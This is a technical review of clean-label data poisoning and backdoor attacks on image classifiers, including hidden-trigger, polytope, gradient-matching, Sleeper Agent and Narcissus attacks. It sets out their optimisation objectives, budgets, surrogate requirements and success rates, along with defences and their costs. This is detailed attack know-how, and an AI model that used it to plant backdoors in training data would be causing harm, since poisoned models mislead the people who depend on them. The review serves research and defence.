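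In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues picked ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. The images were 224 pixels square, the patch was 30 pixels square (less than 2% of the area) and the budget was 16/255. The victim used AlexNet, an older image network, and retrained only its last layer to distinguish the two classes. The researchers added 100 poisons to 800 clean images of the target class. The poisoned model was 98.2% accurate on clean test images, compared with 99.3% for the unpoisoned model. Accuracy on source images with the patch fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, so the poisoned model classified 56.3% of them as the target class.

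They also compared this with BadNets, which uses visibly patched source images with false labels. The table shows their results converted to attack success rates, in per cent.

| Poisons added | BadNets | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| 400 | 77.7 | 78.6 |

The optimisation kept the labels correct and the patch hidden while reducing the attack's success very little. However, the comparison used a weak version of BadNets. Every layer before the last was frozen, so the network could not learn to detect the patch. BadNets does much better when the victim trains the whole network, as in Tajalli and colleagues' tests.

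The size of the patch mattered far more than the perturbation budget. A patch 15 pixels across succeeded 37% of the time and one 60 pixels across 88%, but doubling or halving the budget changed the rate by less than three percentage points. In a test with twenty classes, the patch succeeded on 69% of images when it only had to work on one chosen source class, but on 31% when it had to work on all of them.

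Saha and colleagues tried one detector, which looks for images that stand out within their class. They specified which class contained the poisons. For each of the ten pairs, the detector removed 135 images, more than the 100 poisons present. In eight pairs, all the removed images were clean. In the other two, 55 and 8 of them were poisons.

### How much knowledge the attack needs

These poisons take less compute to make than some other optimised ones. The most direct way to optimise a poison would be to calculate, after every small change to it, how the victim's trained model would change, which requires simulating the training over and over. Feature matching avoids this simulation by relying on the assumption that if two images have similar features before training, the network will treat them alike afterwards. Saha and colleagues needed about five minutes on one graphics processor to make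 100 poisons, though they made 400 and kept the best 100.

But the attacker still has to run thousands of iterations on a network whose features resemble the victim's. Abbasi and colleagues note that clean-label and feature-collision attacks typically need more elaborate optimisation, inside knowledge of the model or surrogate data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes feature collision as well suited to victims who adapt a cleanly trained network with a small poisoned dataset, but brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture and training settings.

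An attacker may easily learn which feature extractor the victim will adapt, because many developers start from the same few public networks, which the attacker can also download. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, still assumes that an attacker using feature collision knows the victim's extractor. But if the attacker guesses wrong, two images that collide in the surrogate network may be far apart in the victim's.

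*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addressed this with an attack called Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisons instead of placing one on top of it. A network's last layer gives each feature vector z a score w·z + b, whose sign decides between two classes. If the poisons surround the target, its features are a weighted average of theirs, with positive weights that add up to one, and its score is the same weighted average of their scores. So if every poison scores above zero, the target does too, wherever the boundary lies. The attacker optimises the poisons on several surrogates at once, hoping that they will also surround the target in a network the attacker has never seen.

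The method is slow because the attacker has to search for the best weights as well as the best pixels. It also stops making progress once the target is just inside the ring of poisons, so a small difference between networks can put it outside again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, solved both problems by making all the weights equal. With k poisons, the attacker now minimises

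‖f(t) − (f(x₁) + … + f(xₖ))/k‖²,

scaled by the size of the target's features and averaged over the surrogates. This puts the target at the centre of the poisons and removes the search for weights.

Aghakhani and colleagues used 18 surrogate models and a victim who retrained only the last layer on 500 images, five of them poisons. A full run of Bullseye Polytope took 47 minutes, compared with 1,002 minutes for Convex Polytope. In a shorter run, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 42.5% of the time and Convex Polytope 37.25%. With ten poisons, their success rates rose to 57.75% and 51.25%, and they took 7 and 603 minutes. Bullseye Polytope's advantage in success rate was larger, up to 27 percentage points on average, when the victim retrained every layer.

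In the main tests, the researchers trained the surrogates on the same images as the victim's network. When the two training sets had no images in common, both attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time. The surrogates therefore have to resemble the victim's network in training data as well as in design.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) compared these attacks under the same conditions, with a budget of 8/255 and only one surrogate. The table gives the success rates in per cent, including those from extra tests that Aghakhani and colleagues ran with the same poisons. The first three columns of figures are for victims who retrained only the last layer, on CIFAR-10 images.

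| Attack | Surrogate is the victim's network | Same architecture, different weights | Other architectures | Trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 6 | 4–7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 4–8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 10 | 6–9 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Hidden trigger | 10 | 6 | 3–14 | 2.7 | 0 |

Feature collision succeeded in only 22% of trials even when the attacker had the victim's exact network, which confirms that the dog and fish test was a favourable case. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials with the exact network, but in only 10% when the victim's network had the same architecture and different weights. With a single surrogate, knowing the architecture therefore helps little unless the attacker also has the weights. Almost nothing worked on networks trained from scratch, whose features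 change throughout training. The exception was Bullseye Polytope, which reached 44% on TinyImageNet. This surprised Aghakhani and colleagues, who had not designed the attack for networks trained from scratch.

Aghakhani and colleagues also adapted their attack to a physical object that may appear at any angle. They matched the average features of the poisons to the average features of several photographs of the same car. Using five photographs instead of one raised the attack's success rate on unseen views by 16 percentage points, to about 50%, without extra poisons.

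A poison's closeness to another class in feature space can also be used to detect it. Aghakhani and colleagues tested a defence that removes any training image whose label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. With enough neighbours, the defence removed nearly all of the five poisons and stopped the attack, but it also removed about 21 of the 495 clean images. It worked less well when there were more poisons, because they can outnumber the clean images around them, and when the target belonged to none of the training classes, because no cluster of correctly labelled images then surrounds the target.

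### Real objects as triggers

Unlike a patch pasted onto a digital image, a pair of sunglasses or a tennis ball looks different as the light, distance and angle change, so a network that has memorised one exact pattern may not respond to it. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) used such objects to compare feature matching with two methods that need more computation. Gradient matching chooses poisons that change the network's weights in the same direction as mislabelled photographs of the object would. Parameter matching chooses poisons intended to reproduce the weights that the network would reach after several steps of training on those photographs.

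They took thousands of photographs of ten volunteers wearing various accessories and of cats beside a tennis ball, a phone or a book, and combined them with public datasets. The poisons were 26 to 30 correctly labelled images of the target class, about 10% of that class, with a budget of 16/255. None showed the object. For comparison, they also added photographs of the object with false labels. Some of the attack success rates were as follows, in per cent.

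| Trigger | Layers the victim trained | Feature matching | Gradient matching | Parameter matching | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | last only | 98.2 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| Sunglasses | all | 99.3 | 99.1 | 65.8 | 99.5 |
| Tennis ball | last only | 93.7 | 95.1 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| Tennis ball | all | 59.2 | 75.3 | 26.9 | 73.0 |
| Phone | last only | 87.7 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 77.9 |
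| Phone | all | 32.2 | 61.5 | 2.2 | 56.4 |

When the victim trained only the last layer, feature matching did about as well as gradient matching, with less computation. Gradient matching was clearly better for the tennis ball and the phone when the victim trained every layer, as expected, since feature matching relies on the features staying the same. The sunglasses worked in either case, probably because they always sit in the same place and cover much of what distinguishes one face from another.

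Correctly labelled poisons also matched or beat falsely labelled ones in most of the animal tests. Dao, Doan and Wong think this is because a few mislabelled photographs show the object in too few positions, whereas each optimised poison can carry features common to many photographs. The attack may succeed somewhat less often on new photographs, since the researchers tested it on all their pictures of the object, including the half they had used to make the poisons.

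The attack's success depended on how features were matched. Saha and colleagues' method, which pairs each poison with one trigger image, succeeded about 1% of the time or less with the tennis ball and the phone when the victim trained every layer. Matching only the average features of the poisons and the trigger images, much as Bullseye Polytope does for several views of a car, raised the success rate to 57.5% for the tennis ball and 30.1% for the phone. The attacker trained three surrogates for both methods, so the improvement did not come from using more of them.

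*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tested the pairing method on sunglasses with the same budget. With 10% of the target class poisoned, the method succeeded between 0% and 30% of the time for four of five pairs of people, whereas gradient matching succeeded at least 97.8% of the time for all five. For the fifth pair, the pairing method succeeded 87% of the time. Adding pictures of the target person in sunglasses also worked 81.5% of the time for that pair, perhaps because the person's ordinary glasses looked similar. The choice of people can therefore matter as much as the choice of algorithm. The researchers also found that unintended objects or people could set off the backdoor, which could alert its victims.

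These attacks still needed a surrogate similar to the victim. Dao, Doan and Wong tested gradient-matching poisons on four architectures, with 20% of the target class poisoned. When the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, the poisons succeeded 81% to 92% of the time on three of the four. When the architectures differed, no poison succeeded more than 2.4% of the time. Poisons made using all four architectures succeeded 87% to 94% of the time on those three, and 37% on the fourth, a small vision transformer. But the surrogates included every victim's architecture, so this test does not show that the poisons would work on an unfamiliar one.

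### A trigger that draws images together

The attacker can also optimise the trigger and leave the images alone. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poison in the Well*, did this with ShadowPrint, a full-size pattern that they blended into images like a watermark. They adjusted the pattern until images of all kinds had similar features once they carried it. ShadowPrint thus matches triggered images to one another instead of to a particular class. (The paper's formula, if minimised as printed, would drive the features apart, so it probably has a sign error.)

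The triggered images already form a cluster, so the victim's network only has to learn which class the cluster belongs to, which takes very few examples. With five correctly labelled poisons in CIFAR-10 (0.01% of the dataset), attacks using a ResNet34 surrogate succeeded at least 96% of the time on three victim architectures. With 25 poisons, they succeeded almost every time. Turner and colleagues' ordinary patch mostly failed even on 1,250 correctly labelled images.

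ShadowPrint also depended less on a close surrogate than methods that match individual images did. Feng and colleagues trained one surrogate on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and reached 91% and 86% on two CIFAR-10 victims. This may be because a single pattern that works on thousands of images has to exploit something that many networks share, whereas a poison made for one image can exploit the quirks of one network.

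However, the trigger cannot be very faint. At an opacity of 0.2, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was above 99% for every pair of surrogate and victim models, but at 0.1 it fell to between 20% and 57%. Optimising the pattern greatly reduced the number of poisons needed, but did not remove the trade-off between opacity and success that Truong and colleagues found with fixed overlays.

### Getting the victim to do the matching

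In all these attacks the attacker computes the match in advance, but some training methods can be made to produce it during training. One is contrastive learning, in which developers train an encoder, a network that outputs features, on unlabelled images. They take two random crops of each image and train the encoder to give both similar features. Someone else can later train a simple classifier on the encoder's features, using a small labelled dataset.

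Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, exploited the cropping step in contrastive learning. Each poison image places a picture from the target class beside a picture of anything else with a patch on it. If one crop falls on the first picture and the other on the second, the victim's own training procedure makes their features similar. The attacker needs some pictures of the target class, but no surrogate model or iterative optimisation. Chen, Gui and colleagues showed mathematically that such a pair of crops is most likely when the two pictures are the same size and touch, with no border, and the patch is at the centre of its picture.

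Earlier attacks had put the patch on pictures of the target class, so that the encoder would associate the two. Chen, Gui and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because at test time the patch has to compete with whatever else is in the picture. Let u be a vector of length one in the direction of the target class, and split the features of a patched picture into a part of length α along u and a remainder r at right angles to it. The similarity that training tries to increase is

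α / √(α² + ‖r‖²).

If α is 3 and the remainder has length 4, the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Shrinking the remainder to length 1, with α unchanged, raises the similarity to about 0.95. Training on patched pictures of unrelated things therefore makes the encoder ignore the rest of the picture when the patch is present.

The new attack was tested with four contrastive methods on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, using about 650 poisons, or 0.5% of the images. It succeeded 65%, 71%, 85% and 97% of the time, while an earlier attack that placed a patch on target-class pictures succeeded 34% to 70% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the new attack succeeded 73% to 86% of the time. The paper also gives the poison rate there as 0.5%, but the 2,500 poisons it mentions would be 5% of CIFAR-10's training images.

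BLTO, a rival attack that optimises its trigger, succeeded about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. Most of that success came from the trigger's resemblance to the target class in feature space, not from poisoning. Even with an encoder trained without poisoned images, 80% to 90% of triggered images were classified as the target class.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) independently tested six such attacks in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, because they wanted to use them as marks that prove who owns a dataset. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Noisy Alignment succeeded more than 88% of the time with all four contrastive methods. On ImageNet-100, its success rate was close to 100% with three of them and about 85% with the fourth. BLTO succeeded more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, but its success rate was about ten percentage points lower on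 ImageNet-100.

The other four attacks were unreliable. Two of them also rely on random crops catching different parts of a composite picture, and neither did better than chance on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the training set, which contained many clean pictures of the target class. Both attacks assume there are none. CorruptEncoder, one of the two, had reached 20% to 55% in Chen, Gui and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, so its results depend heavily on the setting.

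Noisy Alignment takes little compute, but its poisons are easy to spot by eye. Each one is two unrelated pictures stuck together, one with a coloured patch in the middle. The attack relies on nobody looking, which is a reasonable assumption for millions of unlabelled images. Chen, Gui and colleagues found that automated detectors could pick out the attack on CIFAR-10 but did much worse on ImageNet-100.

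Developers can block the attack by changing how they crop. When Chen, Gui and colleagues required every crop to cover at least 80% of the picture, each crop included parts of both halves, and the attack's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. But accuracy on clean images also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%, because contrastive learning depends on varied crops.

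## Gradient matching, which optimises every poisoned image

Feature matching mostly fails when the victim trains every layer from random weights, so the attacker needs another way to predict a poison's effect. Gradient matching uses the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Each training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient, so an attacker who controls the gradient's direction has some control over what the network learns.

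### A problem inside another problem

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* treats feature matching and most other attacks as shortcuts to solving a single underlying problem. For an attack on one test image xₜ, which the attacker wants the network F to label y, the problem is to

choose Δ to minimise L(F(xₜ; θ(Δ)), y), where θ(Δ) minimises the training loss on the poisoned dataset.

Here L is the loss function, Δ is the set of changes to the poisoned images, within the perturbation budget, and θ(Δ) is the weights that result from training on those images. This is a bilevel problem because the attacker's minimisation contains the victim's.

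The difficult term is θ(Δ). An attacker can solve the inner problem exactly for some simple classifiers, but can find a deep network's final weights only by training it. An exact method would therefore have to retrain the network after every small change to the poisons and trace each pixel's influence back through all of training, which takes roughly 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10. Earlier researchers had traced it through 60 to 200 steps. Their attack failed on deep networks, and they concluded that these networks might resist poisoning better than other models.

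Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, looked only two steps ahead. Starting from weights θ₀, a surrogate takes two ordinary training steps on data that includes the poisons:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(θ₀) and θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(θ₁),

where L is now the training loss, ∇L is its gradient and α is the step size. The attacker measures the loss on the target image at θ₂, calculates how each poison pixel affected it, and adjusts the pixels to lower it.

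Poisons made this way with a single surrogate steered that network but failed on newly initialised ones. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged the results from 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. Between adjustments to the poisons, every surrogate trained for another epoch (one pass through the data), and any that finished training restarted from new random weights. This meant the poisons had to work at any stage of training and from many starting points. Looking more training steps ahead would not necessarily have helped, because numerical errors build up with each step and the poisons become too closely fitted to one training run.

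MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to succeed on deep networks trained from scratch. Making 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on one graphics processor. But each time the attack simulates future training steps, it uses the clean images as well as the poisoned ones, so the computation required grows with the dataset.

### Matching directions

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) removed the need to look ahead through future training steps. Training on the target image with a false label would lower the attacker's loss at every step. An attacker who cannot change labels can instead alter correctly labelled images until training on them moves the weights in the same direction.

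Let gₜ be the gradient of the loss on the target image with its false label, and gₚ the sum of the gradients for the poisons with their correct labels. The attacker takes a cleanly trained surrogate, keeps its weights fixed, and changes the poisons' pixels to minimise

1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The formula does not depend on their lengths, which vary so much during training that matching them at every stage would be infeasible.

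An example with two weights shows why alignment helps the attacker. If gₜ is (3, 4) and gₚ is (4, 3), both have length 5 and the cosine between them is 24/25, or 0.96. A training step of size 0.01 on the poisons changes the weights by −0.01 × (4, 3). This changes the attacker's loss by about −0.01 × (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) = −0.24, even though the victim was only fitting correctly labelled images. If gₚ were (4, −3), the cosine would be 0 and the same step would leave the attacker's loss almost unchanged.

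In general, a small enough step lowers both losses whenever the cosine is positive. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the cosine stays above some positive value after some point in training, the attacker's loss approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce it. The proof uses the cosine between the attacker's gradient and the gradient of the whole training set, of which the poisons are a tiny part. It also assumes the gradients align at weights the attacker has never seen, although the attacker matched them at only one set of weights. Measurements on a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, suggest the assumption can hold. After an early phase, training on clean data moved the weights against the attacker's goal, but with the poisons present the average alignment stayed positive throughout.

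A search like this can end in a poor solution, so Geiping and colleagues restarted it eight times from different random changes and kept the best-aligned set of poisons. Matching gradients on several surrogates at once also makes the poisons less dependent on one network, but the attacker has to train each surrogate. A cheaper technique deals with the random crops and flips that most developers apply to their training images. With one surrogate and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned at a budget of 16/255, the attack always succeeded if the victim did not crop or flip, but only 32.5% of the time if the victim did. Applying random crops and flips while making the poisons raised this to 91.25%. Using eight surrogates instead gave 78.75%. (The paper's table lists that last test as one without cropping or flipping by the victim, which is probably a misprint.)

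Geiping and colleagues compared objectives by putting the feature-matching formulas into the same procedure as gradient matching. Against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, while Bullseye Polytope's formula succeeded 3.75% of the time and feature collision 1.25%. The full MetaPoison method reached 42.5%. On a six-layer network with a budget of 32/255, Bullseye Polytope's formula succeeded 79% of the time and gradient matching 86%. Matching features can therefore work without a pretrained network if the victim's network is shallow, but it rarely works on a deeper one.

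Gradient matching did less well under the conditions of *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, with a budget of 8/255, where the earlier attacks had an average success rate below 3%. Poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on another ResNet-18, 36% on a MobileNet-V2 and 8% on a VGG11, an older design. Making the poisons on six surrogates, two of each architecture, raised the rate on VGG11 to 35%. *SAGE* still uses gradient matching as a benchmark attack on networks trained from scratch.

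### Poisoning ImageNet

The formula involves only the poisons and the target, so evaluating it takes no more computation when there are more clean images. This allowed Geiping and colleagues to attack the full ImageNet dataset, which has more than a million training images. They started from networks that anyone can download and made the poisons in under four hours of processor time. They estimated MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

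With 0.1% of the images poisoned and a budget of 8/255, the attack compromised standard networks trained from scratch, including ResNet-34. With half as many poisons, it succeeded on a ResNet-18 for eight of ten targets, with one victim network trained per target.

All the poisons came from one class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.1% of the dataset is about one whole class, and the attacker would have to control nearly every picture of, say, a Labrador retriever. The attack can still work if the victim collects only some of the poisons. In a small test, it succeeded in three of five runs when the researchers randomly removed 70% of the victim's training images, both clean and poisoned.

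Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models without revealing their design. They raised the budget to 32/255 for this test. The false label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but came first in only one.

### From one image to a trigger

These poisons affect one chosen image, and the method does not extend easily to more targets. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate fell from 90% for one target to 36% for four. A backdoor, by contrast, has to work on images the attacker has never seen.

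In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) achieved this by changing the gradient that the poisons match. They pasted a small coloured patch onto many images from a source class, gave these images the target label, and averaged their gradients. They then altered correctly labelled images of the target class so that their gradient matched this average. If the attacker wants dogs with a patch to be classified as cats, every poison is a slightly altered picture of a cat. As in Saha and colleagues' attack, the patch appears nowhere in the training data.

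A surrogate trained only on clean data becomes a poor approximation of the victim as the poisons improve, because the victim trains on the poisons and ends up with different weights. Souri and colleagues therefore retrained the surrogate four times while making the poisons, each time on the dataset with the current poisons in it, and continued from the new weights. They also poisoned the images with the largest gradients instead of a random selection. The table shows how these additions affected the success rate on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, 1% of the images poisoned and a budget of 16/255.

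| Version of the attack | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the same corner | 19.25 |
| Patch at random positions | 33.95 |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42 |
| Random positions and selected images | 63.49 |
| Random positions, retraining and selected images | 85.27 |

Retraining eight times instead of four added only about one percentage point to the success rate. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, retraining twice raised the rate from 22% to 44%.

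Sleeper Agent needs fairly large changes to a fairly large number of images. On CIFAR-10, reducing the poisons from 500 to 50 cut the success rate from 85% to 25%, and halving the maximum pixel change to 8/255 cut it to 37%. Success also depends on the surrogate model used to make the poisons. Poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time on other architectures. Using four surrogates, none with the victim's architecture, raised the average to 54%, and using six, including one with the victim's architecture, raised it to 73%.

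### Optimising the trigger as well

Sleeper Agent works with whatever patch the attacker chooses. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) first optimises the trigger, computing a single pattern that makes a cleanly trained surrogate classify source images as the target class. It then uses gradient matching to make the poisons.

To measure what this added, they compared an optimised patch with an ordinary one of the same size, without retraining the surrogate for either. The table gives success rates in per cent, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and the surrogate and victim sharing an architecture. The last row gives Souri and colleagues' own results for the full Sleeper Agent.

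| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch, no retraining | 57.42 | 15.00 | 25.25 |
| Optimised patch, no retraining | 95.92 | 41.68 | 97.35 |
| Full Sleeper Agent | 78.84 | 75.96 | 86.60 |

Optimising the patch added 45.76 percentage points on average. The gain was smallest on MobileNet-V2, where the trigger search also went badly and the full Sleeper Agent did much better.

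Lederer and colleagues also tried a faint pattern covering the whole image. Adding it to correctly labelled images, without optimising each image, succeeded 82% to 96% of the time on the three networks. Gradient matching raised this by only 4.95 percentage points on average. It helped more on handwritten digits, raising the average from 79% to 97%. The simpler attack had succeeded only about a quarter of the time there for some pairs of digits. Optimising every image separately may therefore add little once the trigger is well chosen, except in difficult cases.

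The optimised pattern also worked better on architectures other than the surrogate's. Poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 82% of the time on VGG11 and 91% on MobileNet-V2, compared with 32% and 29% for Sleeper Agent with one surrogate. Poisons made on MobileNet-V2 succeeded only 32% of the time on ResNet-18. Some of these attacks might have succeeded without the poisons, because a pattern designed to fool a clean surrogate can sometimes fool a clean victim too.

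### Conditions for a trigger to work

In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved an upper limit on how often a backdoor fails on new images. The limit is roughly proportional to the network's loss on the poisoned training set divided by the share of the target class that is poisoned. It holds if the trigger meets three conditions. The trigger must make a cleanly trained network misread the image, be similar from one image to the next, and be a shortcut, meaning a pattern so simple that even a linear classifier could use it to separate poisoned images from clean ones. The first condition agrees with Turner and colleagues' finding that clean-label attacks work better when the image content is less useful for classification.

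Yu and colleagues built an attack to meet these conditions. It covers most of the image with noise that misleads a clean network, and it puts a shortcut pattern in the upper left corner. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a budget of 16/255, the noise alone succeeded 22% of the time, the shortcut alone 30%, and the two together 93%. They then compared the attack with earlier ones, first limiting every trigger to 16/255 in both training and testing, then using each attack's own settings. Some of the success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

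| Attack | Trigger limited to 16/255 | Own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 93 | 93 |
| Hidden trigger | 75 | 95 |
| Sleeper Agent | 61 | 71 |
| Narcissus | 50 | 92 |
| Turner and colleagues | 23 | 96 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with other papers. Souri and colleagues measured 3.5% for the hidden trigger attack and 85% for their own, on the same network and dataset and also with 1% of the images poisoned at 16/255. Each team found its own attack the most effective, but their tests differed. Yu and colleagues count test images that already belong to the target class, which adds at most ten percentage points, and their main tests use one target class, while Souri and colleagues drew pairs of classes at random. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap between 3.5% and 75%, so the two teams' versions of the hidden trigger attack probably differ too.

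In the same experiments, Yu and colleagues also tested an unoptimised poison, adding one fixed pattern of random noise to correctly labelled images. At a strength of 16/255 it succeeded 12% of the time, hardly better than no backdoor, but at 32/255 it succeeded 99% of the time. In that setting, optimisation mainly let the attacker use a trigger half as strong.

Further training on clean images cut the success rates of Yu and colleagues' attack and seven earlier ones to between 10% and 13%, about the same as for a model with no backdoor.

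### What the averages hide

Most of these success rates are averages over a few randomly chosen targets or pairs of classes. Geiping and colleagues usually used ten, so a single target that always resists the attack lowers the average by ten percentage points. Souri and colleagues report that their attack succeeded more than 95% of the time in most trials, so a few poor results pulled the average down to 85%.

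Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured this spread for gradient matching. They tried to get each of 100 airplane test images from CIFAR-10 misclassified as each of the nine other classes, training eight victim models per attempt. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded on all eight victims and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

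To predict which images would be hard to poison, they then trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often the networks labelled each test image correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 airplanes that the networks classified most consistently, and 93.83% of the time on the 50 they classified least consistently. A clean network's confidence at the end of training did not predict whether the attack would succeed.

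Poisoning more images did not remove the difference between hard and easy targets. For one set of hard targets, raising the poison rate from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 72.5%. Lower poison rates could widen the difference. With dogs as targets, the attack succeeded on 96% of hard images and 99% of easy ones at a poison rate of 1%, but on 26% of hard images and 66% of easy ones at 0.1%.

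Some of the easy targets may have needed little or no poisoning. Xu and colleagues tested 9,000 combinations of image and false label across the ten classes, and a clean network already gave the false label in 1,135 of them. They excluded these from a later analysis but apparently not from this comparison. The measure also separates extremes better than it ranks ordinary images. Its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, and it did not work consistently on TinyImageNet. A defender could use it to find some of the most vulnerable images in advance, but could not assume that the rest were safe.

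The averages also apply only when the attacker has the exact image the model will later see. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on a real car photographed from many angles. With one photograph, Witches' Brew succeeded mainly on views from nearby angles. With ten, matching gradients by cosine similarity succeeded on 30% to 82% of new views, depending on the victim model's architecture.

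Chen, Zhao and colleagues improved on this by matching the gradients' lengths as well as their directions. A network already classifies the poisons correctly, so their gradients are short, and the gradients of clean images can outweigh them even when the poisons' gradients point the right way. Including length raised the average success rate by 19.49 percentage points, to 83%. The improved attack succeeded 54.92% of the time for other objects photographed against two backgrounds in different lighting.

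Both versions were sensitive to how the victim prepared the images. If the attacker allowed for random crops and flips and the victim used none, the success rate of cosine matching fell from 82% to 12%. Compressing all the training images as JPEGs cut the improved attack's success rate from 90.13% to 0.07%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 84%. Storing the pixel values with less precision cut the success rate to 2.48% and lowered clean accuracy only to 89%.

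## Narcissus, which optimises one trigger, and the choice of images to poison

Gradient matching computes a separate change for every poisoned image, and it usually needs a surrogate trained on data much like the victim's. Lederer and colleagues found that a well-chosen trigger could achieve most of the attack's effect without gradient matching. An attacker who optimises only the trigger needs much less computation and may need to know much less about the training data.

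### A pattern that points into the target class

In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who supplies only part of a dataset, such as one of many people sending in photographs to train a face recognition system. This attacker has many pictures of the target class (their own face) but cannot see anyone else's, and may not know who the other people are. Earlier clean-label attacks needed images from every class, which Turner and colleagues used to make the poisons hard to classify and Souri and colleagues used to train the surrogate.

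The attacker first trains a surrogate on public images of a similar kind. Zeng and colleagues used Tiny-ImageNet to attack CIFAR-10, and a collection of celebrity photographs to attack a different set of faces. They then trained the surrogate briefly on the target-class images so that it learned what distinguishes that class. Finally, they searched for the single pattern δ that minimises

L(f(x₁ + δ), t) + … + L(f(xₙ + δ), t),

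where x₁ to xₙ are the attacker's images of the target class t, f is the surrogate and L is the loss. Each step averages the gradient over a batch of images, changes the pattern slightly to lower the loss, and clips any value that exceeds the perturbation budget.

All the images in this formula already belong to the target class, so the Narcissus trigger makes pictures of birds look even more like birds to the network. Zeng and colleagues describe the trigger as pointing towards the inside of the class. They argue that this direction depends mainly on the birds themselves, and much less on the other classes, which the attacker cannot see. Lederer and colleagues' trigger instead pushes images of another class across the boundary into the target class, so it depends on where that boundary lies in the surrogate.

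Zeng and colleagues tripled the strength of the trigger at test time, from 16/255 in the poisons to 48/255. To see why this helps, suppose a network's probability of answering "bird" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a score, and the trigger adds 2 to the score of any image. A bird with a score of 2 rises to 4, which raises its probability from 88% to 98% and cuts its loss from 0.13 to 0.02. A truck with a score of −3 rises only to −1, a probability of 27%. If the trigger is three times as strong and its effect grows in proportion, the truck's score reaches 3 and its probability 95%. They did not triple the trigger in a version for physical objects, because an attacker cannot control the exact pixel values that a camera records.

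Narcissus also adjusts far fewer numbers than gradient matching. Its trigger is the size of one image, which is 3,072 numbers on CIFAR-10, however many images will carry it. Gradient matching adjusts each poison separately, so 500 poisons involve about 1.5 million numbers. When the target class changes, the attacker can reuse the surrogate's training on public images and repeat only the brief training on target-class images.

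### What the original tests found

Zeng and colleagues compared Narcissus with earlier attacks at very low poison rates, using one target class per dataset. PubFig contains 12,454 photographs of 83 public figures. The table gives success rates in per cent. The Sleeper Agent rates cover only one source class, because that attack is not designed to work on all of them.

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10, 25 poisons | PubFig, 3 poisons | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 poisons |
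|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | changed | 88.12 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Blend | changed | 77.99 | 30.17 | 0.47 |
| Turner and colleagues | correct | 3.21 | 0.15 | 1.72 |
| Sleeper Agent | correct | 6.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Narcissus | correct | 97.36 | 99.89 | 85.81 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. The poisons made up 0.05% of the dataset for both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but the 25 poisons in CIFAR-10 were 0.5% of the target class, while the 50 in Tiny-ImageNet were 10%, because Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of only 500 images each.

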